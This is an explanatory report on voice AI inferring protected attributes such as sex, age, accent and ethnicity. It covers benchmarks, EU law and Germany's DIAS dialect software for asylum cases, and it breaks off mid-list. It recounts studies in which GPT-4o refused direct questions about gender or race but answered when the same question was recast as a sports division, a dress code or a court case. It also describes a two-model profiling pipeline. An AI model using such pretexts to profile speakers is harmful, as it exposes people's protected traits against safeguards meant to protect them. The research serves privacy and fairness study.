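# Should voice AI infer protected attributes from how someone sounds?

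## What a voice reveals and what it means to infer from it

Voice inference means working out an attribute of a speaker, such as sex, age or regional origin, from how they sound rather than what they say. People do it all the time. Engineers have long built classifiers for single attributes, and general-purpose AI systems that take in speech directly can now do much the same without being designed for it. The practice becomes contentious when it involves a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic protected by equality or data protection law. The usual examples are race, sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, although the lists differ between laws.

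In a three-second recording, a caller to a clinic says, "Hello, I'd like to move my appointment to Thursday." The words reveal little beyond the appointment, but a listener might conclude from the voice that the caller is a woman, that she is over sixty, that she smokes or has a cold, that she grew up in Poland and learned English later, and perhaps that she is well educated and a bit anxious. Listeners tend to infer sex and age first. *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* reports an experiment in which listeners, free to describe voices in their own words, usually began with physical characteristics such as these.

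Such impressions form very fast. Lavan (2023), in *The Time Course of Person Perception From Voices*, played 618 listeners recordings of 100 people holding the vowel "ah", cut to between 25 and 800 milliseconds. After 25 milliseconds, listeners already agreed closely about age, sex and health. Agreement about education and poshness started lower but was substantial by 400 milliseconds. The listeners shared an idea of what an older or sicker person sounds like, but their agreement doesn't show that their impressions were accurate. Every speaker was between 20 and 25 years old and none had a diagnosed voice disorder, so the recordings held little real variation in age or health to detect.

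### Bodily and learned cues

Speech scientists describe a voice as the product of a source and a filter. Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds (the source) vibrate, and the throat, mouth and nose (the filter) strengthen some of the resulting frequencies more than others. *Hearing the physical condition* compares the two to a violin's string and hollow body, which both shape the note. Listeners hear the rate of vibration as pitch. The resonances, called formants, give a voice much of its timbre and are lower in a longer vocal tract.

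Pitch and formants both depend on anatomy. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* reports that men's vocal folds average about 16 mm long and vibrate about 120 times a second, while women's average about 10 mm and vibrate about 200 times a second. The vocal tract is about 18 cm long in men and 15 cm in women. (In a simple model of the tract as a tube closed at one end, the lowest resonance is the speed of sound divided by four times the length, or roughly 490 Hz for men and 580 Hz for women.) Within one sex, these cues are a much weaker guide to the body. According to *Volitional exaggeration of body size through fundamental and formant frequency modulation*, neither explains much of the variation in size among men.

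Anatomy limits the range of a person's voice, but habit strongly affects where in that range they speak. The pitch gap between men and women is wider in Japanese than in Dutch. *Sexual Identity, Gender-Nonconformity, and Acoustic Speech Characteristics* (Szalay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) links this difference to how much each culture values a voice that matches the speaker's sex. Children provide even better evidence of habit's influence, because their vocal tracts show no consistent sex difference before about age eight. *Gendered speech development in early childhood* (Wong, Koeppe and colleagues, 2026) measured the speech of 110 children. Three-year-olds already differed by sex in their "s" sounds and in the overall scaling of their vowel resonances, which they must have learned from the people around them.

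*Separated and reunified*, a study of Cantonese speakers, describes voice quality (how breathy, hoarse or creaky a voice sounds) as partly biological and partly picked up from other members of a community. The biological part can be a sign of the health of the vocal tract, so a rough voice on the clinic's line may or may not indicate illness.

Rhythm, which here covers speech rate, pausing and timing, depends heavily on what the speaker is doing. Wong and colleagues describe two German studies in which boys spoke faster than girls at ages six to eight, while girls spoke faster at eight and nine. The researchers attributed the reversal to the task. The younger children repeated sentences they had heard and the older ones read aloud, so the measure probably reflected reading skill.

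Accent is entirely learned. *Linguistic Processing of Accented Speech Across the Lifespan* notes that children who move to a new region are very good at acquiring the local way of speaking. So an accent is evidence of where and among whom someone learned to talk.

### Two ways to build a voice assistant

How many of these cues reach a language model depends on the system's design. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two designs. In a transcript-first system, which early versions of Alexa, Siri and ChatGPT's voice mode used, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text and the language model receives only the text. It would get the same nine words from the clinic's caller as from a man of 25 who said the same sentence, provided the recogniser made no mistakes. A transcript can still hint at who is talking through vocabulary and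 grammar, but it loses pitch, resonance and accent.

*Beyond Transcription* (2025) examined the encoder in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The encoder converts sound into vectors (long lists of numbers) before any text appears. A simple classifier reading those vectors recovered the speaker's sex with 94.6% accuracy. The information is lost only later, when Whisper turns the vectors into text.

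An audio language model, which takes in sound directly, has no such handover. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, set out the usual steps. The system slides a short window along the waveform and extracts acoustic features at each position. If the recording has T samples, the window covers W of them and moves on by H each time, the number of slices is

L = ⌊(T − W) / H⌋ + 1.

The system processes the clinic call without at any step separating the spoken words from the speaker's voice. At 16,000 samples a second, the call has 48,000 samples. The system divides these into 298 overlapping slices, each 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds after the last. An encoder converts the slices into vectors, and the text prompt (say, an instruction to act as a receptionist) becomes vectors of the same size. The system then joins the two sequences end to end and passes them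 to the language model. The model predicts its reply one word or word fragment at a time, each based on the whole joined sequence and the reply so far.

Some models don't even have an encoder. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. and colleagues, 2026) describes one, Google's open model Gemma-4 12B. A single linear projection maps each 40-millisecond frame of raw sound straight to a vector of 3,840 numbers. The clinic call becomes 75 vectors, and the language model's 48 layers do all the remaining processing. Other designs convert sound into tokens from a fixed inventory, which can lose vocal detail that continuous vectors keep, according to *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

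Developers switched to direct audio because it preserves emphasis, laughter and the presence of several speakers, and because it shortens the wait for a reply. It also preserves cues to protected attributes, which are often the same as the useful cues.

### Four meanings of "infer"

People arguing about whether such a model "infers" someone's sex or origin can easily confuse four different events. Suppose an audio language model takes the clinic call. An analyst may be able to work out the caller's sex from the model's internal vectors, which makes the attribute recoverable. The model may never mention her sex but still reply differently than it would to a man, which is silent use. It may tell the caller that she sounds like a woman in her sixties, or output a label to that effect, which is a stated inference. Finally, the clinic's system may keep "female, 60+" in her file or send her to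 a different queue.

Each of these can happen without the next. Whisper shows recoverability without use, since the speaker's sex can be read from its encoder but a correct transcript is the same for everyone. Audio language models can also fail to use what they encode. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the vectors of one layer, to judge which of two stretches of speech had the higher pitch. The probes were right 97.9% of the time in Gemma-4 12B and 88.0% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model from Alibaba. When asked directly, the models were right 49.4% and 54.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on labelled examples and given the boundaries of each stretch. Recoverability also differs by attribute. Across three speech encoders, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness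 Fix* (2026) reports best scores of up to 0.94 for sex, 0.70 for accent and only 0.40 for five age bands, on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is 0.50 for sex and about 0.2 for the other two.

The most important case for what follows is a model that uses vocal cues without stating an inference, and the evidence that this happens is real but uneven. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) cloned voices in six English accents and collected 2,880 replies from three models to the same set of questions. When asked to name the accent, the models were right 19.4% of the time, against 16.7% by chance, and 95% of their answers were "Mainstream US English". Yet 18 human raters, who did not know which accent had prompted each reply, judged the replies to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly less helpful than those to US English. So a model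 can be barely able to name an accent and still respond differently because of it. However, each accent had only one male and one female source voice, so quirks of individual voices or of the cloning could explain part of the gap, and an automated judge's scores, pooled over all the replies, showed no significant effect of accent. *VIBE* (2026) supports the general finding with real recordings, as all eight models in its accent comparison shifted their output significantly on at least two of five open-ended tasks.

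A model that silently uses a speaker's voice may not even assign the speaker to a category. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female profession for a speaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the female one 49.9% of the time for the lowest-pitched eighth of voices and 68.2% for the highest-pitched eighth. In a related task with adjectives, the researchers artificially lowered the high voices, and the difference in responses between these and naturally low voices nearly disappeared. A man with a high voice would presumably get some of the same treatment as women.

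A system can state an inference without acting on it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, nine open models named the speaker's gender correctly 92.9% of the time on average and almost never declined, but their answers were only recorded as test results. A system also doesn't have to go through the four events in order. A call router could send high-pitched callers to one queue without the word "woman" appearing in any reply or record.

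This matters for remedies because training a model to decline most directly changes what it states. Tests of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, give some reason to doubt that such training also changes how a voice affects the model's other answers. Holtermann et al. found that its audio version consistently declined to infer gender. A study by He et al. asked GPT-4o for promotion advice on 43 synthetic voices, all saying "I consider myself a great construction worker". It favoured promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices (65%) and 8 of the 23 female ones (34.8%). The sample was small and some variations of the test showed little or no bias, so this evidence is only suggestive.

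### A group or a person

Speaker identification establishes which person is talking, whereas voice inference assigns a speaker to a group, so a system can label the clinic's caller "female, 60+" without identifying her. Rahul and colleagues found that the two also differ inside Gemma-4 12B. In its deeper layers, the information needed to tell known speakers apart declined sharply, while sex stayed more accessible. Identification carries its own risks, as He and colleagues showed by getting GPT-4o to name public figures from their voices, with accuracy from 11.5% to 100% depending on the person.

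The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives biometric data special protection only when someone processes it to identify a person uniquely. The EU AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, as personal data produced by technical processing of bodily or behavioural characteristics, whether or not the data identifies anyone.

### Which attributes the laws list

Three European lists matter here. The GDPR names special categories of personal data that organisations may process only under strict conditions. The AI Act bans biometric categorisation systems, which sort people by their biometric data, when they are used to deduce attributes on a closed list. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination and can represent ordinary equality law.

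| Attribute | GDPR special categories | AI Act ban | EU Charter, Article 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethnic origin | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade union membership | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health or disability | Health | No | Disability |
| Genetic characteristics | Yes | No | Yes |
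| Language | No | No | Yes |
| Sex | No | No | Yes |
| Age | No | No | Yes |

Sex and age, the first things listeners mention about a voice, appear only in the last column. Labelling the caller "female, 60+" therefore falls outside the GDPR's special categories and the AI Act's list, although the GDPR's general rules still cover the label. If the clinic serves her worse because of it, she may have a claim under equality law. US employment law also protects sex and age (from 40), along with race, colour, religion, sexual orientation, national origin and disability.

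The terms in the table also need care, because some can be inferred from a voice only through a chain of guesses. Accent is a property of speech, while nationality is a legal status that the EU's Racial Equality Directive does not cover, according to training slides from ERA, the Academy of European Law. Ethnic origin is broader, and in a case about Danish public housing, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) explained that it rests on a set of factors such as nationality, religion, language, cultural and traditional origin, and background. Race is a social classification, usually by descent and appearance, and no acoustic cue measures it. The caller with the Polish accent may hold a British passport, belong to Poland's German minority, and be Black or white.

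Sex and gender identity need to be separated in the same way. Wong and colleagues define sex assigned at birth as a determination based largely on external inspection of the body, and gender as a person's deeply felt identity. One speaker's voice can contain conflicting cues. Testosterone treatment thickens a trans man's vocal folds and lowers his pitch, but it should not change how he pronounces "s", and any change there comes from learning. Research on voice AI mostly uses "gender" for whatever label the dataset supplies, which may be a recorded sex or the speaker's own description, so a classifier's accuracy measures how often it reproduces that label.

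## How accurately each attribute can be inferred from voice

Accuracy varies widely between attributes. HearSay, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues released in January 2026, shows this variation in tests of 13 models on eight attributes. It contains 22,064 audio clips, most of them from public lecture videos. To label the clips, an AI agent read the lecturers' official biographies and other public records and marked each attribute as either stated outright or deduced. The researchers discarded the deduced labels and checked the rest by hand. They took the weight and health data, and some of the age data, from existing audio datasets.

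Each model received a clip with an instruction to ignore the words and profile the speaker from the sound. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the answer matched the label. Refusals counted as wrong answers. Some models refused often on some attributes, so the raw scores can understate what they can infer. The table also includes scores that exclude refusals, calculated from the paper's figures. "Open models" are the nine that the paper classes as open source, and "chance" means picking at random among the categories in the paper's examples.

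| Attribute | Categories | Chance | Open models, average | Open models, refusals left out | Best of all 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 50% | 92.89% | 93.5% | 96.44% |
| Accent | 7 | 14.3% | 25.90% | 25.9% | 54.05% |
| Age | 4 | 25% | 30.51% | 30.8% | 50.32% |
| Weight | 4 | 25% | 25.02% | 28.3% | 43.77% |
| Health | 2 | 50% | 42.94% | 47.8% | 49.60% |
| Income | 3 | 33.3% | 25.87% | 32.4% | 61.19% |
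| Social class | 3 | 33.3% | 26.63% | 28.0% | 47.16% |
| Education | 4 | 25% | 14.52% | 15.3% | 58.25% |

Chance is only a rough baseline here. The published prompt lists no answer options, so a model can lose a point by saying "university-educated" when the label is "master's degree", which may be why some averages fall below chance. The judging could also be generous. The paper's examples of successful inference include a guess of 50 to 60 years old for both a speaker labeled "senior adult" and one labeled "the elderly".

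### Sex and gender

Gender is the only attribute that many audio models infer reliably, and other studies besides HearSay support this finding. Engineers were achieving high accuracy well before audio language models existed. *Voice Gender Scoring and Independent Acoustic Characterization of Perceived Masculinity and Femininity* (2021) reports about 95% accuracy for ordinary classifiers using acoustic measurements of adult speech. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) compared eight speech models and found high accuracy in most of them.

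GPT-4o can also infer gender from voice, although OpenAI trained it to decline. In *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o refused every direct question about the gender of 43 synthetic voices. When asked instead whether a rock climber belonged in the male or female division, it answered and was right 90.7% of the time. It was right 93.2% of the time on a similar prompt about a school dress code. When told to propose a salary of at least 50,000 for women and at least 80,000 for men, it gave salaries that matched the voice's gender in 97.7% of cases (42 of 43). Synthetic voices are probably an easy test, since a vendor has reason to make each one sound clearly male or female.

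In HearSay, by contrast, a GPT-4o audio model scored 4.26% on gender. It refused 63.44% of the requests and was right on only about 12% of the rest, far worse than chance. This is likely because many of its replies were noncommittal and the judge didn't count them as refusals. Whatever the cause, a low score on a benchmark like this is weak evidence that a model can't make the inference.

Accuracy also varies by model and by set of recordings. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) tested four models on Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers, using 120 samples per group. Qwen and Gemini models scored just under 90% on gender, while Gemma scored 37.9%. Phi-4 scored 21.9%, though a Phi-4 model had scored 79.07% in HearSay. It identified none of the men correctly in the Common Voice test, labeling 67% of them female and giving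 no usable answer for nearly all the others.

Nearly all of these figures describe speakers recorded in a dataset as male or female. HearSay has two gender categories, and *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026), which checked what models volunteer about speakers, counted only "male" and "female" as a reported gender. With only these options, either answer is wrong for a non-binary speaker. Linguists have written about transgender voices for years (the audit *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) cites Zimman's work on identity and embodiment, for example), but tests of machine accuracy for trans and non-binary speakers are hard to find.

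A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still fail on a small group. Suppose that 1% of speakers are trans and that a classifier gets every one of them wrong and 94% of everyone else right. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 94%, or 93.1%, so failing on every trans speaker lowers the overall figure by less than one percentage point. The previous section described cues, such as a trans man's lowered pitch alongside an unchanged "s", that give some reason to expect more errors for trans speakers, but how many more is not known.

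### Accent

HearSay sorts accents into seven broad categories: English, Germanic, Romance, Slavic, Arabic, South Asian and East Asian. The open models averaged 25.90%, nearly twice chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 54.05%. This is also one of the cleaner results in the benchmark, because the speakers may all have read the same text, in which case their choice of words couldn't reveal their accents. The models' explanations include words such as "Stella", "snack" and "slabs", which appear to come from a standard passage that accent researchers ask people to read aloud.

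Prompting a model to reason step by step may improve its accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that it raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy on accent by 22.1%, though it isn't clear whether they mean percentage points. They also report that Kimi-Audio's accuracy on income fell by 13.7%. This second figure can't be in percentage points, because the accuracy started at only 1.98%.

What counts as a correct accent differs between studies. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* scored accents against nationality, so "Scottish accent" was right for a British speaker, while "Hispanic accent" was too vague to be right for a Mexican one. By that rule, a model that correctly heard a Polish accent in the clinic's caller would be marked wrong if she held a British passport. In large collections of found speech, the labels can themselves be model predictions. *SPARC* (2026), one such collection,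 takes its accent labels from an existing classifier and its age and sex labels from other models. Testing a new model against such labels measures only how closely it agrees with the models that produced them.

### Age

General audio models are poor at inferring age. The open models' 30.51% accuracy on HearSay is only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing among its four age groups. One reason could be that models tend to guess ages in the middle of the range. In the Common Voice test, *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* found that all four models' guesses clustered between 30 and 39. Even when guesses within five years counted as correct, no model was right about more than 3.3% of speakers aged 50 and over. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* likewise found that elderly speakers were the hardest group overall.

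A model's results also vary a lot with the recordings. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* reports that Qwen3-Omni was substantially better than Qwen2.5-Omni at recognising elderly speakers and children, but in HearSay the newer family did worse, with 20.75% for Qwen3-Omni-Flash against 26.90% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Qwen2-Audio's results differ even more. In preliminary tests in *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), it got the speaker's age right 68.0% of the time on Common Voice, where random guessing gives 17.3%. It scored 23.18% in HearSay.

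The two tests divided ages differently, which may explain some of this. Qwen2-Audio may also have been trained on the Common Voice clips used to test it. Three of the four models in the *Demographic and Linguistic Bias* study correctly identified the language of every Common Voice clip, across nine languages, and the researchers suspected that the clips had been in the training data. If Qwen2-Audio had been trained on them too, its 68% would be weak evidence of how well it can judge age from an unfamiliar voice. This report discusses purpose-built age estimators under age checks.

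### Race and ethnicity

There is much less evidence on how well machines infer race. He, Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4o clips from Fair-speech, a Meta dataset in which speakers report their own ethnicity. They ran ten clips from each of seven groups through three prompts. Each prompt gave GPT-4o a list of options and a pretext, which was helping students understand stereotyping, judging a dress-code case, or adjudicating in a rape case. GPT-4o had refused all direct questions, but it answered these prompts somewhat more than half the time.

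| Self-reported group | Answers out of 30 | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 23 | 21 | 91.3% |
| White | 13 | 8 | 61.5% |
| Hispanic, Latino or Spanish | 20 | 8 | 40.0% |
| Asian, South Asian or Asian American | 14 | 1 | 7.1% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 18 | 0 | 0% |

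GPT-4o was right in 38 of 119 answers (32%), compared with 14.3% for random guessing among seven groups, so voice may well carry some signal. The counts here are calculated from the paper's percentages.

The 91.3% is the share of Black speakers GPT-4o labelled "Black". It doesn't show how well the model can tell Black speakers from others, because the paper doesn't report how often it labelled other speakers "Black". A model that answered "Black" for every clip would score 100% on Black speakers and zero on every other group. GPT-4o clearly did better than that, since it got some white and Hispanic speakers right, but we can't tell how much better without knowing which labels it gave in its 81 wrong answers.

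The result is also tentative because the 23 answers about Black speakers came from only ten clips. One of the three prompts described the speaker as the defendant in a rape case, which could bring out a stereotype regardless of the voice. The experiment had no transcript-only comparison and no second set of recordings, so it is unknown whether the result would hold elsewhere.

Studies of human listeners don't fill the gap. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024) asked people to assign a race or ethnicity to synthetic voices, one built to sound African American and one white. This is a sensible way to test whether a voice gives the intended impression, but it can't measure how accurately listeners infer race, because a synthetic voice has no race.

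### Health and weight

HearSay's health scores look odd at first. Eight of the nine open models landed between 45.70% and 49.60%, and the ninth refused most of the requests. The reason is probably simple. There are only two possible answers, healthy or ill, so a model that can't hear any difference will score somewhere near 50%, whether it guesses or gives the same answer every time. (In the second case its score is just the share of clips with that label.)

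The clips don't contain speech, either. They are 1,452 recordings of coughs, laughs, sighs and throat clearing from a dataset called VocalSound. In one of the paper's successful examples, the model classified a speaker as ill because a sigh was low-pitched and lacked energy, though neither trait establishes illness. The result suggests that these general models can't tell ill people from healthy ones by a sigh or a laugh. It tells us little about screening tools that look for one disease in speech, which this report covers later.

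The open models averaged 25.02% when sorting speakers into four weight categories, almost exactly chance, on a dataset of 345 speakers with measured height and weight. A weak result is expected because pitch and resonance explain little of the variation in body size among men. Excluding refusals raises the average to 28.3%, and Phi-4 reached 43.77%, so a small effect is possible.

*AudioPrivacy* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more alarming conclusion, that large multimodal models can profile people precisely. Its dataset contains 227.3 hours of recordings from 1,000 Chinese speakers, labelled with 11 attributes, including body measurements. The recordings include singing and footsteps as well as speech, and the study found that even sounds that don't involve the voice leak personal information. Footsteps may well be a good guide to someone's size, but a voice assistant would rarely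 pick them up.

### Income, class and education

In the published abstract of HearSay, Wang and colleagues describe audio models as "effectively profiling social attributes", but their averages don't support that as a general statement. Across the open models, average accuracy is below chance for income, social class and education, and excluding refusals only brings income up to about chance.

The evidence that income and education can be inferred from voice has to come from individual models. Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored 61.19% on income and 58.25% on education. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.58% on income, but it refused 46.33% of the requests, and about 64% of the answers it gave were correct. Luck is unlikely to explain these results.

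However, Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored 8.02% on social class, the worst of all 13 models. Class and income tend to go together, so a model that could infer income from voice should do better. The paper also compares only the highest score that any of the 13 models achieved on each attribute with chance, and this selection will make audio look good even if most of the models score no better than chance.

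A model can score well without using the recording if it always gives the same common answer. For example, a model that answers "middle income" for everyone will be right as often as that label occurs. Wang and colleagues checked for this by asking each model the same questions many times with empty audio and counting how often it gave each answer. They then measured how often it gave the most common of those answers when it had a real recording. A model that uses the recording should give that answer less often, because it won't fit every speaker. If the two rates are nearly the same, the recording is making little difference.

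MERaLION and Kimi-Audio showed almost no change. MERaLION's 51.74% on income, the second-highest score in the results table, therefore probably reflects a default answer that happened to match many of the labels. Kimi-Audio had the same problem but scored 1.98%, presumably because its default answer matched very few.

Even this explanation doesn't quite fit the reported figures. A fixed answer can score 51.74% only if about half of the income clips have that label. But the paper describes its categories as well balanced, and a fixed answer would score about 33% on three balanced categories. Either the income labels are unbalanced, the judge was lenient, or MERaLION picks up a little more than the empty-audio test suggests.

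Qwen3-Omni-Flash did move away from its blind answers, so the recording evidently affected its answers, and its income score needs another explanation. But a recording of a lecture contains much more than a voice, and the models could have used the words despite the instruction to ignore them. In the paper's examples, one model's explanation for "middle class" cites the speaker's vocabulary and sentence structure. Another explanation, for "Ph.D.", is based partly on the formal, academic setting.

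The researchers tried to rule out the words by giving models only a transcript. Accuracy dropped well below chance, and they concluded that the information must be in the sound. This is not a strong control. A score below chance usually means that models declined to answer or gave replies that fit no category, and a refusal counts as wrong even if the text is full of clues. Transcripts also leave out the sound of the room, the microphone and the audience, which differ between a university lecture hall and a community event and may indicate a speaker's education or income quite well. Even if the voice itself does help, the model may not be detecting income directly. If the high earners in the sample were mostly older men, for instance, a model could do well by detecting sex and age.

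Wang, Yang and colleagues report far higher numbers, with an average score of 86.7 out of 100 over twelve attributes, including occupation, habits and marital status. Their system, Gifts, uses two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives a transcript and a description of the sounds, and writes guidance on what to listen for. Gemini 1.5 Pro predicts the attribute from the audio. Claude then writes short questions to test the prediction, Gemini answers each with "true", "false" or "uncertain", and Claude either accepts the prediction or returns it for one more attempt. Finally, Claude combines the results from several clips of the same person.

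This is an impressive attack on privacy, but it is very weak evidence of what voices reveal. The researchers invented the 80 people in the main test. They collected audio typical of each attribute value, such as the sounds and conversations of a particular occupation, and assigned it at random to speakers from Common Voice. A speaker's own voice therefore has no link to the assigned income or marital status, so the scores of 87.5 for income and 95.7 for marital status must come mostly from what people say and from background sounds. A second test used 40 characters from American television dramas. An actor's voice can't reveal a fictional lawyer's income, although it may reflect how actors think lawyers sound.

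The scoring is also more forgiving than HearSay's, because it gives partial credit for near misses on most attributes. The most useful figures in the study are those for Claude working only from transcripts and sound descriptions. It scored 83.5 on income and 82.7 on education, and the full system added just four points to each. On accent, by contrast, the full system raised the score from 23.4 to 78.8. Access to the audio made an enormous difference for an attribute that people really do express in their speech, and hardly any for the social ones. (Health rose from 45.4 to 97.8, but the recordings of patients came from several different clinical datasets, so a model might have benefited from differences in how they were made.)

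When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were wrong about a person's income or class, they guessed too high more than 90% of the time.

### Sexual orientation

Sexual orientation is the attribute with the least support, because published machine tests of inferring it from voice are hard to find. *Just Because We Camp, Doesn't Mean We Should* (2024), a paper on the ethics of modelling queer voices, cites a well-known machine study by Wang and Kosinski, but that study used photographs of faces. Much of the voice research the paper cites concerns human listeners. For example, Mack and Munson studied how the quality of a man's "s" influences ratings of his sexual orientation.

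Research of this kind studies how a stereotype, the "gay lisp", shapes what people think they hear. Listeners could all agree that a man sounds gay and be wrong. A classifier trained on their ratings would reproduce the stereotype, and could score high accuracy when tested against those ratings. Testing whether orientation can be inferred from voice would require recordings of people who had stated their own orientation, and then a second group of speakers from somewhere else to see whether the result held.

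### Base rates

If someone did build a good classifier for an attribute like this, how far one could trust its result for a particular caller would still depend partly on the base rate, the share of the population that has the attribute.

Say that 5% of speakers have the attribute. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who have it, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 90% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 callers, 50 have the attribute and the classifier flags 45 of them. The other 950 don't have it, but the classifier flags 10% of them anyway, which is 95 people. It has now flagged 140 callers and is right about 45, or 32%. In general,

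share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)),

which here is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 0.32.

If 5% of people have an attribute, a classifier that is 90% accurate both for people who have it and for people who don't will be wrong about two out of three people it flags. A classifier that never flagged anyone would be more accurate overall, at 95%. If half of people had the attribute, 90% of the flags would be correct. This is why the problem hardly arises for sex, and why a benchmark with evenly balanced categories can make flags for rarer attributes look more reliable than they are.

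If 5% of callers have the attribute, getting 90% of the flags right would require a specificity of about 99.5%, or five false alarms among the 950 callers without the attribute instead of 95. The published results for GPT-4o on ethnicity don't include a false-alarm rate, so this calculation isn't possible there.

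## From accent to country of origin: dialect software in German asylum cases

False alarms are especially serious in asylum cases because few uses of voice inference have higher stakes. Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used dialect recognition software called DIAS (*Dialektidentifizierungsassistent*) to help check where asylum seekers come from. The software identifies a speaker's dialect, and BAMF uses the result to assess country of origin, which can't be heard directly in a voice.

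Asylum decisions depend on the applicant's country of origin because officials have to judge what would happen to them there. Cecilia Manzotti's *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin* (2024) traces DIAS to the large arrivals of 2015 and 2016 and to the scandal of Franco A., a German far-right extremist who obtained protection by pretending to be Syrian.

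### A picture and a phone call

Juliane Beck describes the procedure in Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026). BAMF uses DIAS on applicants over 14 who have no identity documents, or whose documents look forged or may come from an illegal source. The test usually takes place when they apply, before the asylum interview. An official dials an internal number, and the applicant describes a picture over the phone in their mother tongue for two to three minutes.

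DIAS compares the recording with its language models, which are stored statistics about each dialect. BAMF built these from its own data and from recordings it bought, mostly from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. The comparison covers pronunciation, how often each speech sound occurs, and sentence structure, so DIAS doesn't work from sound alone. Its report gives a set of percentages, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. The report goes into the applicant's file, and officials use it to prepare interview questions.

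The software covers five broad groups of Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf) as well as Dari and Farsi. For anything else, the report should read "other language" or "other dialect". BAMF added Pashto in July 2022 and stopped using DIAS on Pashto speakers in April 2023, although the Pashto model remains active. It said that skipping the test would speed up the many Afghan cases. Opposition members of parliament found this explanation odd, since the tool is supposed to make officials' work easier. BAMF must at least have thought it could decide those cases without the test.

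The members raised the point in a parliamentary question. The government's answer of 20 November 2026, *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, 2026), shows that use of DIAS has fallen sharply. The last column is calculated from the answer's figures.

| Year | Uses of DIAS | First asylum applications | Uses per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
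| 2022 | 28,595 | 217,774 | 13.1 |
| 2023 | 43,231 | 329,120 | 13.1 |
| 2024 | 5,376 | 229,751 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 2,942 | 113,236 | 2.6 |
| 2026, to 31 October | 2,983 | 56,942 | 5.2 |

The remaining use was concentrated in five branch offices (Heidelberg, Schwerin, Braunschweig, Halberstadt and Leipzig), which accounted for 86% of all uses in 2024, compared with 17% in 2022. Whether an applicant had to take the test may have depended a good deal on where they applied.

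### What the recognition rate measures

BAMF puts the recognition rate at up to 85%, according to Beck. An earlier answer from the Bundesregierung, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2023), gave about 80% for the Arabic dialects in 2017 and about 87% in 2023, after further training. Manzotti reports an official figure of 75% for the other languages in 2022. These rates are far better than the accent scores of general audio models in HearSay. The difference is plausible because BAMF's system is purpose-built and gets minutes of speech in the speaker's own language.

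But the figures don't measure how often DIAS is wrong about asylum seekers. Members of parliament asked for that in 2023, and the government replied with the results of what it calls overall tests and said that an "error rate" in the sense of the question did not exist. To calculate one, BAMF would have to know where the applicants came from. It could make a partial estimate from people who took the test and later produced a valid passport.

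The Technische Hochschule Nürnberg, a university of applied sciences, carried out an outside evaluation in 2024, but as of June 2026 Beck was still waiting for the white paper, which had no publication date. Beck also learned that BAMF last properly checked the training data in 2023 and has bought no new recordings for training since, even though the way people speak keeps changing.

Mark Liberman, director of the Linguistic Data Consortium, doubts that the Persian side of the system can work well. He told AlgorithmWatch for *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* that spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto have no sharp boundaries between them, and that drawing some is "probably pretty much hopeless". The article notes that he is not an expert on these languages. The system has since dropped Pashto but still covers Dari and Farsi.

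### Four steps from a voice to a false claim

Suppose that DIAS does recognise dialects well. To get from there to doubt about an applicant's story, an official has to accept a chain of four premises:

1. DIAS has recognised the applicant's dialect.
2. The dialect shows which region the applicant comes from.
3. The region shows which country.
4. If that isn't the country the applicant named, the applicant has probably given a false one.

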